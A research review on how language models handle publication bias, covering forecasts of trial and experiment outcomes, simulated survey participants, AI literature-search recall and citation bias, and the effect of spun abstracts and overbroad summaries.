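Lee argues that models inherit the positive skew of the literature and proposes to test this with 200 to 500 completed trials from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Several models would estimate each trial's probability of success using only what was known at its start: the hypothesis, drug, disease, phase and design. Lee expects them to give systematically high probabilities to trials that failed.

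In a second experiment, the models would make the same forecasts with no background material, with related successful trials, with related failed trials, with both, or with both plus an analysis of why the failures happened. Lee predicts that seeing only the successful trials will make the forecasts worse than having no background. The paper reports no data from either experiment.

The first test has two weaknesses. Many completed trials have public results, so a model might reproduce an outcome from its training data instead of predicting it. And if models do overpredict success, that alone won't show that journals are the cause. The people who write trial protocols hope that the drug will work, and optimistic wording from those protocols in the prompt may raise the model's predictions.

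Optimism can also come from the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. *OptimismBench* (2026) compared 11 models before and after this stage. The later training reduced bias in the probability judgements of all five Qwen models tested but made all four Llama models more optimistic. Lee's suggested follow-up would better account for this source of optimism by comparing medical fields to see whether models make larger errors where publication bias is worse.

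### Predicting clinical trials

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already run a test much like Lee's first one. In *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?*, they asked several language models whether trials would succeed and compared them with HINT, an older system built specifically to predict trial outcomes.

| Model | Successful trials it identified | Failed trials it identified |
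|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 | 96.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 15.0% |
| HINT | 57.7% | 47.3% |

The language models called nearly every trial a success, as Lee's hypothesis predicts. But a model that cannot predict trial outcomes might also default to "yes", and HINT's more balanced answers were hardly better than chance. The GPT-4o result is also shaky because it seems to rest on only about 43 trials, and the paper's text gives the model's rate of correctly identifying failures as 21.4%, which contradicts the table. The GPT-3.5 result covers more than 2,000 trials.

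Newer models do better. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, addressed the memory problem by using only trials that had no public results before a cutoff date. They searched journals, company statements, news and blogs for early mentions of each result. A manual check of 50 trials found only one doubtful case, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn. Their later test set has 240 trials and a cutoff of August 2025.

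GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each reached a balanced accuracy of about 74% when predicting whether a drug would significantly beat its comparator. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of "yes" cases and the share of "no" cases that a model gets right, so a model that always predicts "yes" scores 50%. GPT-5 must therefore have identified at least 47% of the failures, even if it identified every success. This differs greatly from the pattern in the older models, although the trials and questions were also different.

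The models were weaker at predicting whether a trial would meet its endpoint. Both scored about 58%, while a simple neural network trained on features such as trial phase and enrolment scored 68%.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test similar to one arm of Lee's second experiment, giving the models the results of about 15 similar completed trials for each prediction. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the endpoint questions from 58% to 63% but lowered GPT-5's from 58% to 56%. When the extra trials misled a model, it had usually failed to account for small but important differences between them and the trial it was predicting.

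Claude Opus 4.5 scored 58% on endpoint questions, down from 80% on an earlier test set whose cutoff fell before the end of the model's training data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen some of the earlier answers in training. That can't explain the whole drop, because GPT-5 fell almost as far, from 78%. The later questions were probably harder too.

Predicting the size of a benefit is closer to the task of summarizing literature. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) had three models predict the difference in outcome rates between two arms of a trial, for 878 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5's predictions had 57% less squared error than a baseline that always predicted the average of earlier trials. When Koyun hid the name and description of the treatment, the reduction was still 46%. So most of the improvement came from what the model had learned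 about typical results for trials with that disease, outcome and type of comparator, rather than about the particular drug.

The model was also overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the actual result only 70% of the time, compared with 58% to 63% for the two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Squared error and interval coverage don't distinguish predictions that are too high from those that are too low, so these scores don't settle Lee's question. Koyun also couldn't rule out that the Claude models had memorized results. The registry is a selected sample too, because sponsors post results for only a minority of the trials due to report them.

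### Forecasts in economics

The best evidence on current models comes from economics. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the registrations and analysis plans of studies whose results came out in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models had no web access. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, answered the 862 from papers released since May.

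Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average of the other papers. Lines of best fit between forecasts and results had slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Astra, where a slope of 1 would mean the forecasts were on the right scale. Five of the six models had fairly well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, with 75% to 83% of results falling inside their 80% intervals.

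These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Lee's hypothesis, in which models predict that every intervention will work as well as it does in the average journal article. Such forecasts would be several times too large in a field like nudging, where journals report much bigger effects than the nudge units' complete records show. Vivalt's models gave different forecasts for different interventions, and most of those forecasts were small.

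However, Vivalt compared the forecasts with reported results, which can reveal a model that amplifies publication bias but not one that only inherits it. Registration in advance limits p-hacking, and nearly all of the studies were randomised, but Vivalt could include only studies that had led to a public paper. Of the 14,103 forecasting questions the models drafted from the plans, only 5,307 could be matched to a reported number. Many of the rest may have been too specific for any paper to answer, but selective reporting would also leave questions unmatched.

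Models seem less cautious when they predict whether science will advance. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), leading models answered yes-or-no questions about whether particular scientific advances would occur, and were right 43.5% to 52.6% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time, so more than half of each model's "yes" answers must have been wrong. This could be the optimism that Lee describes, although predicting a breakthrough is quite different from estimating the effect of a treatment.

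### Simulated participants

A larger group of studies uses models as stand-ins for the people in an experiment. Researchers describe a person in the prompt, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman, include the experimental message and ask how she would answer the survey. They repeat this with many invented people and different messages, then calculate the effect from the answers. They don't ask the model what published studies found. Good answers depend on how people talk and react, which a model can learn from forums, news and novels as well as from journals. However, the model may still match the prompt to a famous experiment in its training data and give the expected answers.

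*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data, so the model wasn't just reproducing memorized results.

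But a high correlation means only that the model ranked the effects well. It systematically overestimated their size, and Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, says the simulated effects were around twice as large as the real ones.

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) found an even larger gap after re-running 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of the participants. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but the effects were two to three times as large as in the human studies (on Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation). When the original study had a null result, the models produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time.

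The simulated effects were two to three times larger than the published ones, which are probably too large already. Publication bias inherited from journals would make the simulated effects only about as large as the published ones, so something else must have made them larger.

One likely cause is that simulated people are too alike. A standardised effect size is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers. If a message moves the average answer by half a point and real people's answers have a standard deviation of 1, the effect is 0.5. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, the same shift gives an effect of 2. Less spread can also make a tiny difference statistically significant, which may explain some of the significant results that Cui and colleagues got where the original studies found none. They suggest that cleaner data could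 be part of the reason.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested this by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At low temperatures they found 12 effects larger than 4, including one of 21.6. No effect in the human replication project they used exceeded 2, even in the original studies. Raising the temperature reduced the effects in most of the experiments.

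The study mainly tested whether simulations can tell solid findings from unreliable ones. It took 14 experiments that a large replication project had repeated with people, nine successfully and five not, and generated 1,000 responses for each setup from GPT-4o and three small open models. The models rarely supported a finding that had failed to replicate with people, whereas they should have confirmed all 14 if they had merely absorbed the original papers. At one temperature, Llama 3 8B supported half of the replicable findings it could be scored on and none of those that had failed to replicate. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77% for Mistral 7B, and GPT-4o reached 67%.

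This is encouraging, but 14 experiments is very few, and some models couldn't produce usable answers for all of them. The scoring also helped the models, because Saynova and colleagues counted a replication as failed when a model's answers were too similar to calculate an effect. A model can therefore get credit for spotting a weak finding just by giving nearly the same answer to every question.

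The exaggeration varies a lot between models. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used language models to simulate an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of news headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. The label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings. It explained 0.2% of the variation in GPT-5.2's ratings and 16.8% in the ratings from Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model. All the models ran at temperature zero, so randomness settings can't explain that difference.

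Asking a model to forecast a finding directly is closer to asking it about a literature. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts. A correlation can't show whether the forecasts were too large.

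### Training on failures

If the mix of successes and failures in the training text matters, adding failures should change what a model predicts. The clearest example comes from chemistry. Lee reports that in 2025 Toniato and colleagues included failed reactions when training a language model, and that its predictions of reaction outcomes became more accurate. Lee also cites work in which a generative model improved by learning only from failed attempts.

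This supports the second half of Lee's argument, that failures contain information a model can use, better than it supports the first. A failed reaction is a fairly clear fact about particular chemicals and conditions, but a null result from a small trial is more ambiguous, and a model would need the sample size and standard error to interpret it. A similar experiment in social science would also lack much of the text it needs, because researchers so often don't write up null results.

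## Which studies an AI search finds and which it misses

An AI tool that searches before it answers can find a published null result that nobody discussed online. But the model reads only what the search returns, and most AI searches return only a fraction of the relevant studies.

Take the sleeping pill again, and suppose that some of its published trials found a benefit and others didn't. A user could ask about it in three ways:

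- For: "Does the pill help people with insomnia sleep longer?"
- Against: "Does the pill fail to help people with insomnia sleep longer?"
- Neutral: "What effect does the pill have on sleep in people with insomnia?"

Ideally, all three questions would bring up the same trials.

### From the question to the model's context

An AI search tool first turns the user's question into search queries. BioMedSearch, a system described in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), uses a language model to split a biomedical question into sub-questions and keywords, then sends them to several databases and the web at once. The user's wording can carry over into these queries. Asking whether a pill improves sleep might produce the query "pill improves sleep duration", while asking whether it fails to might add "no effect" or "ineffective".

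Database queries generally cover only a paper's title, abstract and keywords. Duyx, Swaen and colleagues (2019), in *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias*, point out that this makes negative results harder to find, because abstracts concentrate on positive ones, especially when a study measured several outcomes. If a trial's abstract mentions longer sleep but only a table shows that night-time waking didn't change, a search for "night-time waking" can miss the trial. This problem also affects ordinary systematic reviews, but a tool that searched full texts would avoid it.

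The tool then ranks the papers. Keyword ranking, often with a formula called BM25, gives a paper a higher score when it contains the words in the query, and rare words count for more. Dense retrieval instead converts the query and each paper into long lists of numbers called embeddings, which represent their meaning. It commonly compares them with

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|),

where q and d are the embeddings of the query and the document, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

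Dense retrieval can find a paper on "hypnotics" when the user typed "sleeping pills", but it handles the word "not" badly. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and Yates (2026) edited documents to support the opposite claim, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, which produced roughly 63,000 pairs of original and edited evidence. The two dense retrievers tested, Qwen3 and Jina, barely distinguished between the two versions, while BM25 did substantially better.

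There is no obvious reason why a retriever that ignores "not" would rank a trial lower for finding no benefit. It should also return similar trials whether a question asks for evidence for or against a treatment. This becomes a problem when a user specifically wants contradicting evidence. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes such evidence in biomedicine as rare and worded differently from supporting evidence, and proposes a separate search for it. The search for support starts with 100 documents and keeps three. The search for contradictions starts with 1,000 and keeps only sentences that contain a negation, such as "no evidence of".

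Ranking can also depend on how an abstract is written. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that retrievers favour documents that are short, match the query near the beginning or repeat its exact words, sometimes over the document that contains the answer. An abstract that opens with "this pill helps people with insomnia sleep longer" would probably rank above one that mentions a null result in its last sentence.

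The version of Elicit tested in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) then kept only the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant and scored each one against the inclusion criteria. One study met all the criteria but was excluded because it scored 4.8 and the threshold was a score above 4.8. The limit on the number of papers has since risen. A July 2026 search for the scoping review *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages* ranked 5,000 records.

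The remaining text goes into the model's context window, which holds the text a model can process at once. If the tool passes on only abstracts or short passages, a null result that appears only in a table won't reach the model, even if the search found the right paper.

### Asking for and against

Most research on question framing concerns the AI's answer rather than its search. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, abstracts of trials from Cochrane reviews. They asked paired questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", and another model judged whether the two answers pointed in the same direction. The answers agreed in 72.0% of cases, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice.

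Framing added about four percentage points to a disagreement rate that was already 24%. The effect grew in longer conversations where the user kept pushing one view. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) also found that models' accuracy on health questions was consistently highest when the question's wording agreed with the truth, lower when it was neutral, and lowest when it contradicted the truth.

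Yun and colleagues supplied the same documents for both versions of a question, so their four points don't include any effect of wording on the search itself. That effect probably depends on the ranking method. With keyword ranking, a phrase such as "no significant difference" should help bring up null results, but with a dense retriever it may have little more effect than another mention of the topic.

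### A preference for famous papers

When models suggest papers from memory, they favour highly cited ones. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers that appeared after its training data ended. The researchers anonymised the citations in each introduction and asked GPT-4, without a search tool, which papers belonged there. About 64% of its suggestions existed, and these had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the references the human authors had chosen.

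The gap remained after the researchers accounted for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue, and they found similar results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Another possible explanation is that a model can reproduce a famous title more accurately than an obscure one, so discarding suggested papers that don't exist may leave mostly famous ones.

A larger study by some of the same researchers helps answer this. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers across many fields. They compared the suggestions that were real papers with an equal number of each paper's own most cited references, and the suggestions still had more citations. About 90% of the suggestions were among the top 10% most cited papers in their field and year. Over 60%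 were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate among the papers' own references.

Newer models also favor highly cited papers. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues hid the citation sentences in 1,746 language-technology papers and had six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, write replacements and name papers to cite. For the same type of citation, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human choices, although the gap was much smaller for citations that disputed or contrasted with earlier work. The models also wrote fewer of these contrasting citations (11% to 17% of the total, compared with 19% for the human authors), and the papers they chose for them were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human choices.

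A failed replication starts out new and little cited, so this pattern could keep corrections out of AI summaries for years. Web search may not solve the problem, since Liu and colleagues found that the softer tone of GPT-5.1's citations was essentially unchanged when the model could search the web.

Favoring famous papers matters for publication bias because positive studies are cited more. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 studies of this effect. According to the James Lind Library's *Citation bias*, it found that significant studies were cited 1.6 times as often as non-significant ones, and that articles with a positive conclusion in line with the investigators' own were cited 2.7 times as often as others. The quality of the research made no difference. A model that favors famous papers could therefore over-select positive studies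 even if it doesn't select for positive results directly.

Much of the citation gap seems to come from where studies appear. In 458 medical articles on 89 research questions, Jannot, Agoritsas and colleagues (2013) found that studies with statistically significant results were cited 2.14 times as often as those without. Adjusting for the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often its articles are cited, reduced the ratio to 1.14, which was no longer significant. This is reassuring about how fairly individual researchers cite, but a model that favours highly cited papers will also favour those from prestigious journals, and so will still select more studies with significant results.

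Spin may also attract citations. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, a study of research on childhood asthma, found that citations seemed to follow papers' stated conclusions and not the underlying data. But when the researchers left out reviews, commentaries and two unusual studies, positive data and positive conclusions were each associated with about three times as many citations.

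This citation bias may not occur in every AI search. Algaba and colleagues tested only what models recalled from memory, and a tool that searches a database might rank papers differently. The experiments with models also didn't record whether the suggested papers had positive or null results.

### How much of the literature the tools find

Librarians measure a search by its recall, the share of all relevant studies that it finds, and its precision, the share of its results that are relevant. All rows but the last in the table below come from *Large Language Models in der systematischen Literaturrecherche* (Klerings, 2025), which reviewed the evidence up to August 2025. The last row comes from *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), which tested deep-research agents against reference lists compiled by experts. The studies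 covered different topics, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Search | Recall |
|---|---|
| Database queries written by people (median) | 88% |
| Database queries written by general chatbots, earlier studies | 4–32% |
| Database queries written by general chatbots, later studies | 15–44% |
| ChatGPT asked to list papers | 4–14% |
| Elicit and Consensus | 20–44% |
| Best deep-research agent, 2026 | 54% |

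Models specially trained to write database queries have reached 97% recall but with 0.03% precision, so someone would have to read more than 3,000 records to find each relevant study.

The deep-research result shows that AI systems are much worse at finding articles than at reading them. Current models recovered more than 90% of the values they needed when the researchers supplied a fixed set of articles and an expert's prompt. But even the best agent missed almost half when it had to find the articles itself, and two systems invented references.

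Lau and Golder give the most detail on where AI searches miss studies. In early 2025 they used Elicit Pro to repeat the searches for four completed reviews, on vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. Elicit found an average of 39.5% of the eligible studies, ranging from 25.5% to 69.2%, while the original searches had found 94.5%. These percentages overstate how much both searches found, because they leave out eligible studies that neither search found. Elicit had higher precision (42% compared with 8%) and found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed.

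Elicit missed 125 of the studies in the original reviews. It found 34 of these but wrongly screened them out, and the other 91 were not in its list of 500. Of those 91, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database that Elicit searches, and 51 of the 76 were open access. So Elicit missed most of the 125 because of its ranking and cut-off, and larger databases or better access to journals would have recovered only some of them. Both Cochrane reviews in the comparison had also searched trial registries, which can contain unpublished results.

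AI searches are also hard to repeat. Leon and Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, compared results from four widely available tools with a set of studies that a librarian had compiled from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They ran 16 searches and recorded up to 20 results from each. Plain-language prompts often returned too few papers and repeatedly produced untraceable or incorrect references, and their results overlapped little with the librarian's set.

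Boolean queries, which combine search terms with words such as AND and OR, produced more references that the researchers could trace, but repeated runs still returned different papers. Leon and Kudelka point out that every reference in a search can be correct while the body of evidence is still unstable. Users who dislike an answer can also fool themselves by running the search again to get different studies, much as the analyst of the sleeping-pill trial tried another analysis.

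In other fields, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compared AI and expert searches in eight projects and called AI a promising collaborator. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested several tools against a published review of 102 articles and concluded that the tools could help with a review but not write one alone.

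### Abstracts, paywalls and retracted papers

Some of Elicit's screening errors suggest another way to lose null results. It rejected one fertility trial partly because the text didn't "explicitly report" live births, miscarriages and several other outcomes. A tool that screens abstracts can easily treat an outcome missing from the abstract as one that was never measured. Authors tend to leave disappointing outcomes out of abstracts, so this error could remove null results more often than positive ones, though Lau and Golder didn't check whether it had.

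Paywalls can prevent an AI tool from reading studies that its search has found. In the mental-health review from 2026, Elicit selected 20 of its 5,000 records for full-text screening but could not get the full text of 10. The reviewers retrieved six of these. None of the six met all the criteria for direct evidence, though three were useful as related material, so the missing texts had little effect on this review. The effect on publication bias would depend on whether paywalled studies in a field have different results from open ones.

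AI tools also fail to filter out retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn, often because of serious errors or misconduct. If a retracted trial reported a large benefit, citing it without a warning puts an exaggerated result back into the evidence. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of nine tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers, 10 of them the most cited in the Retraction Watch database. The researchers asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether the paper had been retracted and why.

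ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the papers. None of the three research tools (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for any paper. In their topic overviews, the nine tools each cited between two and eight of the 15 papers without a warning. A tool could also avoid this error by failing to find a paper, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean that the tool reliably warns about such papers. As in the other studies, the answers weren't stable. When Labenbacher and colleagues asked every question a second time, the score changed in 3% of cases for ChatGPT 4 and 25% for Consensus.

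### Whether null results go missing more often

Low recall does not by itself make publication bias worse. The worked example had 169 significant published trials, with an average effect of 0.50, and 166 nonsignificant ones, with an average effect of 0.14. A search that finds 40% of each group returns 68 significant trials and 66 nonsignificant ones. The average effect is still 0.32, though the estimate is less precise because it uses fewer trials.

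Now suppose the search finds 40% of the significant trials but only 25% of the others. It returns 68 and 42, and the average is

(68 × 0.50 + 42 × 0.14) ÷ 110 = 0.36.

The true effect is 0.20, so the amplification ratio rises from 1 to about 1.3. The 40% and 25% are invented, with their ratio chosen to match the 1.6-fold difference in citations that Duyx and colleagues found.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues from earlier research, including Duyx and colleagues' work on citations, that retrieval can bring positive evidence into a model's context more often than negative evidence. The inference is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured whether AI searches miss null results more often than positive ones. Existing evidence shows that AI searches miss many studies and that models favour highly cited papers when they suggest references from memory.

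A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could take completed systematic reviews, label each included study as positive or null on the review's main outcome, and run the same question through several tools in its three phrasings. They would then compare recall of positive and null studies of similar size, age and journal prestige. Repeating each search would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

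Lau and Golder's lists of found and missed studies would be a good place to start, but they are too small to answer the question. Only the fertility and breast-reconstruction reviews directly compare treatments in a way that suits this labelling, and together they include 89 publications. Researchers would need about 150 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 25% recall.

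## How models read a single exaggerated or weak study

After a search finds a trial, the model has to work out what the trial showed, and the abstract can make this harder. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 60% of abstracts contain spin when the trial's main result is not significant. These abstracts often also include the numbers that undercut their wording.

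### An experiment with 30 cancer trials

Yun and colleagues tested whether spin sways models anyway by reusing material from a 2014 experiment on clinicians and cancer researchers. The 2014 team had collected 30 abstracts that described a cancer treatment too favourably, although the trials had found no significant difference on any primary outcome. They had also rewritten each abstract without spin, staying within 25 words of the original length. In both versions they replaced treatment names with labels such as "treatment A", so that readers couldn't rely on what they already knew about a drug.

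One abstract describes a trial of 400 postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer. The median time until the disease progressed, which was the main outcome, was 5.4 months with treatment A and 3.4 months with comparator B. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' rates of progression, was 0.92 in A's favour. But its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, and the p-value was 0.43, so the trial didn't show that A was better.

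The spun abstract concludes that A was "at least as effective" as B, with results "slightly favoring" A. It also reports that responses lasted a median of 19.0 months with A and 10.8 months with B. That comparison covers only the patients whose cancer responded, about 35 women in each group, so the groups no longer have the balance that randomisation created.

The neutral version concludes that A was "not more effective" than B. It omits the two median response times but keeps a significant ratio for the duration of response. It adds that 35.4% of patients on A and 33.5% on B had died, and that the time until treatment failed did not differ significantly. The two versions differ in content as well as tone, so a reader has some reason to rate them differently. But both describe the same trial and include its main result.

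Yun and colleagues tested 22 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, several Llama models and seven medical models. They first explained what spin is and asked the models whether each of 60 abstracts contained it. The models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97% and GPT-4o mini 85%, while some of the weakest models gave the same answer for every abstract. Medical training didn't help, as the medical models averaged 63%, about the same as general models with downloadable weights.

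The researchers then asked each model, this time without mentioning spin, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The average rating was 3.38 points higher for the spun abstracts than for the neutral ones, compared with a difference of 0.71 among the human experts in 2014. Every model showed a larger difference than the experts, ranging from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B. The experts also rated the spun trials as slightly less rigorous and less important, which suggests that some of them had noticed the exaggeration.

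### Recognising spin without correcting for it

Models that were good at detecting spin were also swayed by it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised spin almost perfectly, yet its benefit ratings rose by 2.50 points, three and a half times the experts' shift. The six models with detection scores above 80% were, in general, more affected than the experts. So a model that can identify spin can still fail to account for it when the question is about something else, and people who ask a chatbot about a treatment seldom ask whether the abstract was spun.

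The test format may have made this worse. The models had to reply with only a number, which left little opportunity to compare the conclusion with the p-value first. Many newer models reason before they answer and might check the main result without being asked.

The spin also carried over into summaries. All 22 models rewrote the abstracts for a fifth grader. Three of the models that were better at detecting spin then rated the treatments from these summaries alone.

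| Model giving the rating | Shift when reading abstracts | Shift when reading plain-language summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

The shifts are almost identical, so the summaries seem to have inherited the spin without adding much. Yun and colleagues are more cautious and say it is unclear whether models amplify spin. No human readers rated the summaries, and the three raters were easily swayed.

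What a parent reads about a leukaemia trial in children might depend on whether the model was given a spun or a neutral abstract. Given the spun one, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote that treatment A hardly changed survival overall, but also that girls who got it did better than boys and that using it "was a good thing for survival". Given the neutral one, it wrote that treatment A wasn't better than the regular medicine.

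### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three remedies. They gave the model its own earlier verdict on whether the abstract contained spin, gave it the correct verdict, or asked it to check for spin and then rate the treatment in the same reply. The table shows how much ratings still rose for spun abstracts.

| Prompt | Average of 22 models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Med42 70B |
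|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of spin | 3.38 | 2.50 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 4.83 |
| Model's own verdict supplied | 2.59 | 1.63 | 1.93 | 1.23 | 4.50 |
| Correct verdict supplied | 1.94 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.07 | 3.70 |
| Check for spin, then rate | 1.14 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.60 |

Having the model check for spin first worked best and brought several models close to the experts' 0.71, although Med42 70B, a medical model, barely improved. It is also the most practical remedy, because the user doesn't need to know beforehand which abstracts contain spin.

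A model could narrow the gap without reading the evidence any better. All three prompts also included an instruction to treat spun abstracts with more scepticism, so a model could simply deduct points whenever the word "spin" appeared. AlpaCare 7B overshot in this way, rating the spun abstracts 1.29 points below the neutral ones when it checked first.

One trial tested whether adding a procedure to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, detects more precancerous changes. It found them in 21.8% of women with the addition and 19.9% without, not a significant difference. The spun abstract highlighted a significant result among women with mildly abnormal smear tests. GPT-4o mini rated the benefit at 7 after reading the spun abstract and 3 after reading the neutral one. Supplying the correct verdict lowered both ratings by a point, to 6 and 2. When the model checked first, its ratings were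 4 and 2.

The remedies were less effective on a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, and no experts rated them for comparison. Average detection accuracy fell to 60%. The models rated spun abstracts 1.99 points higher when the prompt did not mention spin and 2.00 points higher when they were given their own verdicts, so those verdicts didn't help. The correct verdicts reduced the difference to 1.05 points. Checking for spin first helped somewhat, but less than it had with the cancer trials.

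Later research has focused on detecting spin. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* reports that a model was 95.8% accurate on 60 test abstracts and flagged possible or probable spin in 44.6% of 663 psychiatric abstracts. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1 on 250 cancer trials.

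Catching a switched outcome, as in the sleeping-pill trial, is a separate task that requires comparing the planned outcome with the reported one. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested small open models on 2,496 such pairs. A vote among three of them was right 90% of the time, though always answering "different" would have been right 79% of the time. Older language models trained specifically for the task did better.

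None of these studies tests whether spin changes a model's view of a treatment. No one seems to have published a repeat of that experiment with models released in 2026, so the 3.38-point shift was measured in models that the leading companies have since replaced.

### Summaries that claim more than the study did

A model can also exaggerate a study whose authors were careful. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

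- dropping the limits on whom it covers, so that a finding about some patients becomes a claim about patients in general
- changing the past tense to the present, so that "reduced" becomes "reduces"
- turning a finding into a recommendation

The results below are for 100 medical abstracts. The second request included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Broad conclusions, simple request | Broad conclusions, accuracy requested |
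|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models more likely to draw a broad conclusion, roughly doubling the odds across those tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the effect may resemble what happens when people are told not to think of something and then can't stop. Asking the models to work step by step made no significant difference. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

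Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did (p = 0.064). With only 100 abstracts, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that its summaries are faithful.

The full articles also had summaries written by experts for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries did not contain broad conclusions significantly more often than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts'. If 20% of the expert summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, that odds ratio would imply about 55% for the models, which is less than three times the share.

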